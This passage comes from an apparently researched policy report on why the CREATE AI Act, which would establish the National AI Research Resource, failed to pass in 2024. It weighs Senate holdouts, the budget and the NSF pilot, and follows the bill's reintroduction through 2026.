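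Leaders negotiated a large year-end spending bill, which collapsed between 18 and 20 December. Its collapse is unlikely to explain why the CREATE AI Act did not become law. By Dowdall's account, talks on the AI package had failed in the first week of December, about two weeks earlier. The spending bill was a possible route for the act in October, but there is no sign that the act was included when the bill collapsed.

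### Who stopped the package

Schumer gave his explanation on the Senate floor on 10 December, three days after the NDAA text appeared. He said that he and Johnson had agreed to keep their committees working toward AI legislation before the end of the year. After the elections, he said, "Senate Republicans chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations". He did not blame Johnson and said the two were still having productive talks. He thanked Young and Rounds, and said a handful of Senate Republicans should not be allowed to stop progress on AI.

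Schumer's account is useful but partisan and imprecise. He described an agreement to keep working, not an agreement to pass a particular package. He also blamed Senate Republicans in general at one point and a handful of them at another. The second version fits the other evidence better, because two Republicans had sponsored the CREATE AI Act and Rounds had added his name to the AI Safety Institute bill as recently as November. Schumer also left out his own choice to use the remaining floor time for nominations. Axios had suggested on election day that he might force a vote on an AI package to embarrass Republicans if the talks failed, but he did not.

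Axios reported that week that lawmakers had hoped to include several AI measures in must-pass legislation but could not because of a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz. The article gave the Future of AI Innovation Act as an example but did not list the CREATE AI Act among the measures Cruz had blocked. He had voted against the CREATE AI Act in July, though, so he was unlikely to have welcomed it in December.

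Cruz gave the closest thing to a Republican account of the failure when he told Axios that he saw the AI bills as an extension of the Biden administration's and the Democrats' approach to regulation. Young rejected this complaint about the Future of AI Innovation Act. He said nobody had ever offered a substantive objection to that bill, and he was happy to rename or edit it. The CREATE AI Act was also associated with Biden, whose 2023 executive order had called for the NAIRR pilot.

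A few senators could keep a provision out of a bill that passed 85–14, probably because of how negotiators decide what to add. Akin described the 93 amendments in September as having the backing of both parties, the relevant committees and the leadership. If the negotiators used a similar standard in December, they would have wanted the agreement of Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee responsible for S. 2714. He could then have blocked the provision by refusing to sign off on it, without holding up the NDAA.

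The election and the holdouts are therefore best understood together. Cruz's opposition was on record months before the election, yet the leaders were still negotiating in October. After 5 November he was also the incoming chairman of the Commerce Committee, and other Republicans had less reason to overrule him for a deal with a departing majority. According to Dowdall, key lawmakers had decided to continue the negotiations under the new Congress and administration, which supports this explanation. It is uncertain whether the deal would have included the CREATE AI Act if Republicans had lost, because the leaders never published a list of its contents.

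### The Take It Down Act

The Senate did pass one AI bill from the July markup, Cruz and Klobuchar's Take It Down Act, which would have made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. The Commerce Committee had not formally reported that bill by December either.

On 3 December the Senate removed the bill from the committee by unanimous consent, according to the action list on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking site. The same day, Schumer offered a new text on Cruz's behalf, the Senate accepted it by unanimous consent, and the bill passed by voice vote. The Senate could have dealt with S. 2714 in the same way, so the long delay in formally reporting it was no barrier to a floor vote.

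The CREATE AI Act and Cruz's bill differed most in who might object. Cruz was the leading opponent of the other AI bills, but he had written this one. The committee also approved his bill without a roll call, while seven members were recorded against the CREATE AI Act at the same meeting. The subject of Cruz's bill helped too, since few senators would want to defend fake pornography, and a criminal ban does not need a new research program or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

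Schumer's speech is also only a partial explanation. After the election, Senate Republicans abandoned a negotiated AI package, and some of them opposed particular bills in it, but they did not abandon AI legislation altogether. A week before he spoke, they had let an AI bill pass without objection.

Even if the Senate had passed the CREATE AI Act by unanimous consent, the bill would still have needed to pass the House. The House received the Take It Down Act from the Senate but did not vote on it before the Congress ended. The DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had passed the Senate unanimously in July and also stalled in the House.

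### The House AI Task Force report

The last endorsement came from the House, where Johnson and Jeffries had set up the House AI Task Force in February 2024 with twelve members from each party. On 17 December, the task force delivered a 273-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The member list in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) includes four supporters of the CREATE AI Act: Anna Eshoo, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Obernolte, who chaired the group.

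In the days before the report's release, one source told Axios that it had a section on civil rights "but no bills are mentioned", while Eshoo told Axios that the CREATE AI Act was mentioned throughout. Both statements could be true, since the source may have been referring only to the civil rights section.

After the report's release, Beyer said in a statement published in Barnabi's *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations* that it "recommends codifying" the NAIRR, meaning writing it into law, and that the CREATE AI Act would do this. Beyer had helped write the report, but as one of the bill's lead sponsors he also had an interest in a strong reading. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic and industrial computer scientists, gave a more detached summary. Its *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging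 Policy Report* (2024) describes a recommendation to develop infrastructure and data for AI research, and mentions neither the NAIRR nor the bill. CRA also noted that the House report set no funding target for AI research, unlike the Senate roadmap, which set one of $32 billion.

The endorsement came too late to help, because the NDAA text had been final for ten days and the House had already passed it. Johnson welcomed the report and said it had given Congress a better understanding of AI, but he did not promise a vote on any bill. S. 2714 reached the Senate calendar on the same day, when it no longer had a plausible way to pass.

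### The end of the bill

Both versions of the CREATE AI Act lapsed when the new Congress convened on 3 January 2025, as did the two committee substitutes and the House committee's $430 million a year. Eshoo, who had led the effort in the House since the task force bill of 2020, retired from Congress the same day. To revive the proposal, supporters would need a new lead sponsor in the House and would have to get it through a Senate committee that Cruz now chaired.

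## Money, the pilot and the bill's later return

The CREATE AI Act may have been weakening well before the December talks, because the NAIRR would have been a large new program at a time when Congress was cutting science budgets, and because the NSF was already running a pilot version without a law. The bill came back in 2025 with a Republican lead sponsor and no stated cost, which makes it possible to test some of the explanations for its failure.

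### A new program in a shrinking budget

In March 2024, Congress gave the NSF $9.06 billion for fiscal 2024. The National Science Foundation's *Fiscal Year 2024 Appropriations* puts this at $479 million, or 5 percent, below the agency's base budget for 2023. FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, reported a cut of 8 percent, apparently because it also counted a one-time supplement from the year before. By either measure, the cut was larger than the $430 million a year that the House Science Committee approved for the NAIRR six months later. That amount would have been about 4.7 percent of the NSF's budget, or 6 percent of its $7.18 billion research account.

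The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a deal to raise the debt limit, had also capped nondefense spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Under a tight cap, money for a new program usually has to come from an existing one. Many of the academics who wanted the NAIRR also depended on NSF grants, so fully funding it could have divided its supporters.

The caps did not prevent Congress from passing the bill, because they limited appropriations and the bill was an authorization. Congress often authorizes much more money than it provides. One analyst told FedScoop that President Biden's budget request for fiscal 2025 was $8.5 billion short of the levels Congress had authorized for the NSF, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Energy Department's science office. The caps would have made it hard to buy the NAIRR's computers, but they covered only the first of the six years in Lofgren's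 text.

### House rules against new spending

The CREATE AI Act seems never to have received an official cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), a table of Senate Commerce bills dated 6 December, omits the act but includes the Future of AI Innovation Act and several other AI bills from the July markup. The office's table for the House Science Committee, dated 18 December, also omits the act but covers five AI bills from the September markup. These omissions don't suggest a hidden problem, because the office covered only some of each committee's bills. For the AI bills it did include, it did not estimate spending that would depend on later appropriations.

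Still, a missing estimate could matter in the House. The House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols* include a Republican rule on bills that leaders schedule under suspension, the House's fast route. The rule requires a cost estimate, and a bill estimated to cost more than $100 million must cut current spending by at least as much. A bill that creates a new program must also eliminate or reduce one of equal or greater size. Lofgren's version authorized more than $400 million in its first year alone, so it would have needed a waiver unless its managers found matching cuts.

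That document is from the Congress that began in January 2025, so its exact wording may not have applied in 2024, but similar rules probably did. According to the protocols, the policy of offsetting new authorizations dates to 2010, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 118th Congress (2023-2024)* mentions protocols announced by the majority leader.

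Party leaders could also waive the suspension rule by a majority vote among themselves. Punchbowl News published an undated list of proposed changes to the Republican rules, including one from Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona to forbid waivers for bills that lacked a cost estimate or full offsets. His proposal suggests that leaders sometimes granted such waivers. So the rule was an obstacle for the CREATE AI Act, but leaders could waive it if they wanted the bill.

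Lofgren's $430 million therefore made the bill harder to schedule, though it would have made the NAIRR more useful if Congress had provided the money. Young's Senate version avoided part of this problem by naming no sum, but it still created a new program without cutting another.

### Would Republicans vote for the money?

In late 2024, Bill Foster said that Republicans would never support anything that might cost money. He was talking mainly about the AI Safety Institute bill, but he told NOTUS that this was "a big constraint on almost anything", so he presumably would have applied it to the NAIRR too.

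The House Science Committee's approval of Lofgren's $430 million a year is stronger evidence against his view than the bill's 12 Republican cosponsors are, because the text they signed included no dollar amount. On 25 September 2024, the committee also approved a bill that authorized $1.1 billion for demonstrations of small nuclear reactors, according to the Congressional Budget Office's December table. Republicans on the committee were clearly willing to authorize large sums for at least some kinds of research.

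Foster's claim is more plausible for floor votes and appropriations than for committee votes, because members can approve an authorization in committee without taking money from anything else. They face a harder choice when leaders want offsets or appropriators have to fit a program under a cap. The telecommunications money in the final NDAA showed that even then, Republican leaders could accept a high cost for a civilian program they considered important.

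### What the pilot did

Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the NSF to set up the pilot. The agency launched it in January 2024 and planned to run it for two years, according to Axios.

The NSF did not have to buy everything the pilot offered. FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* (2025) reported that by April 2025 the pilot was drawing on resources from 14 government agencies and 26 outside partners, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. It had supported more than 340 research projects across 40 states and Washington, D.C. That is a respectable number for a program without a law of its own, but it is a poor measure of demand because it does not show how many applicants the pilot turned away or whether those it accepted got as much computing as they needed.

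The pilot's limits were the best argument for a law. In May 2024 the NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told FedScoop that the agency was trying to extend its partnerships but needed more money to continue the work. He thought it could run the pilot projects for "a year, maybe more". A company that lends computing power for a trial may not want to lend it indefinitely, and researchers can't easily plan long projects around a resource that might disappear. Donald Trump's campaign promise to repeal Biden's order added to that risk.

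The same facts also gave Congress a reason to wait. Panchanathan estimated that the money would last until at least May 2025, and the pilot was planned to run for two years, until January 2026. The pilot therefore faced no immediate shutdown if members did nothing in December 2024. Lofgren's substitute made waiting part of the bill by tying the full NAIRR to the pilot's success.

No member appears to have cited the pilot as a reason to delay the bill in 2024, so its effect on their decisions is uncertain. Like the pilot, the AI Safety Institute was running without a law authorizing it, and Trump's promise threatened both. Jay Obernolte pushed hard to write the institute into law before the new Congress, but that bill also failed. Greater urgency might have won the NAIRR more attention in the lame-duck session, but would not necessarily have overcome Senate opposition.

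Trump rescinded the order that created the pilot in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman later confirmed to FedScoop that the pilot was still in effect. In July 2025 Senate appropriators proposed $30 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). This was a committee proposal, not a final appropriation, but it shows how Congress could support the program without passing the CREATE AI Act. The proposed amount is about 7 percent of the yearly sum in Lofgren's text, so researchers may have missed out on most of that funding without the law.

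### A cheaper bill with a Republican sponsor

Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the bill in the House as H.R. 2385 on 26 March 2025, with Obernolte, a member of the House majority, now leading it. The new version authorized no specific sum and let the NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. The sponsors said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure", according to CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025).

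CRA attributed both choices to the budget climate and expected cuts. It worried that without money from Congress, the NSF would have to fund the NAIRR from its other programs, and it doubted that donations could make up the difference. This is good evidence that cost shaped the bill in 2025, but weaker evidence about 2024, because the original bill had named no sum either and the budget outlook had since worsened.

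On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29–0. Members had first adopted a substitute by Obernolte and an amendment by Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR resources work together, according to the committee. Unlike the 2024 voice vote, the recorded vote left no doubt about Republican support on the committee, and the majority leader's current protocols give priority to bills with such votes.

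The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) still authorized no money. The NAIRR would draw on contributions from federal agencies, state governments and outside partners. Agencies could also provide funding, and the NSF could charge fees as long as it kept a free tier. The substitute kept Lofgren's condition about the pilot's success, again with no deadline, and still identified the pilot by Biden's order, which Trump had rescinded 17 months earlier.

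At the same markup, the committee voted 33–0 for an NSF program on AI education. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the sums in that bill at about $1.1 billion a year. The committee was therefore willing to approve some new spending, which is further evidence against Foster's broad claim, at least at the committee stage.

But the debate on another bill showed why the NAIRR's sponsors might not have asked for a sum as large as $430 million. That bill would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, supported a higher figure but did not want the authorization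 to "undermine future progress on the bill", so the increase was left for later negotiations.

### The Senate bill and the larger packages

The Senate sponsors took longer to reintroduce the bill. In April 2025 a spokesperson for Todd Young told FedScoop that they were still changing the text, and they introduced it on 29 April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), S. 4441, has the same four original sponsors as the 2023 bill. Chuck Schumer and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, later joined them, according to BillTrack50.

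S. 4441 also specifies no funding amount, but unlike the House substitute, it would require the NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year of enactment, regardless of how the agency judged the pilot. The senators kept Young's simpler management structure from 2024 and dropped the privacy and civil rights reviews and audits. This shortened the bill and removed language that some Republicans might have disliked. The bill did not include the requirement Ted Cruz sought in 2024 for written consent before personal data went into the NAIRR, and it removed some of the privacy checks that could have addressed his concern in another way.

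The bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and BillTrack50 lists that referral as the bill's last action. Nothing indicates that Cruz refused to schedule it, and the sponsors themselves lost more than a year by delaying. Still, the bill has made less progress in the Senate under Republican control than it did in 2024, when Maria Cantwell chaired the committee.

Obernolte has also included the NAIRR in a larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft he wrote in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Roll Call, it would write the NAIRR and the AI standards center into law, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. The override would last three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Another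 package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, includes the NAIRR and a separate section on the pilot.

CRA wrote in 2025 that the bill's prospects were unchanged and that it would need a broader package to advance. The CREATE AI Act had been in the same position before the 2024 defense bill. Obernolte's draft could bring the bill to the floor, but it would also tie a research program with little organized opposition to a much harder fight over state powers.

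As of December 2026, neither version of the CREATE AI Act has become law. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists the June committee vote as the last action on the House bill. Removing the price and putting a Republican in charge won a unanimous committee vote, but neither chamber has held a floor vote. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes one of them or adds the NAIRR to a larger bill.
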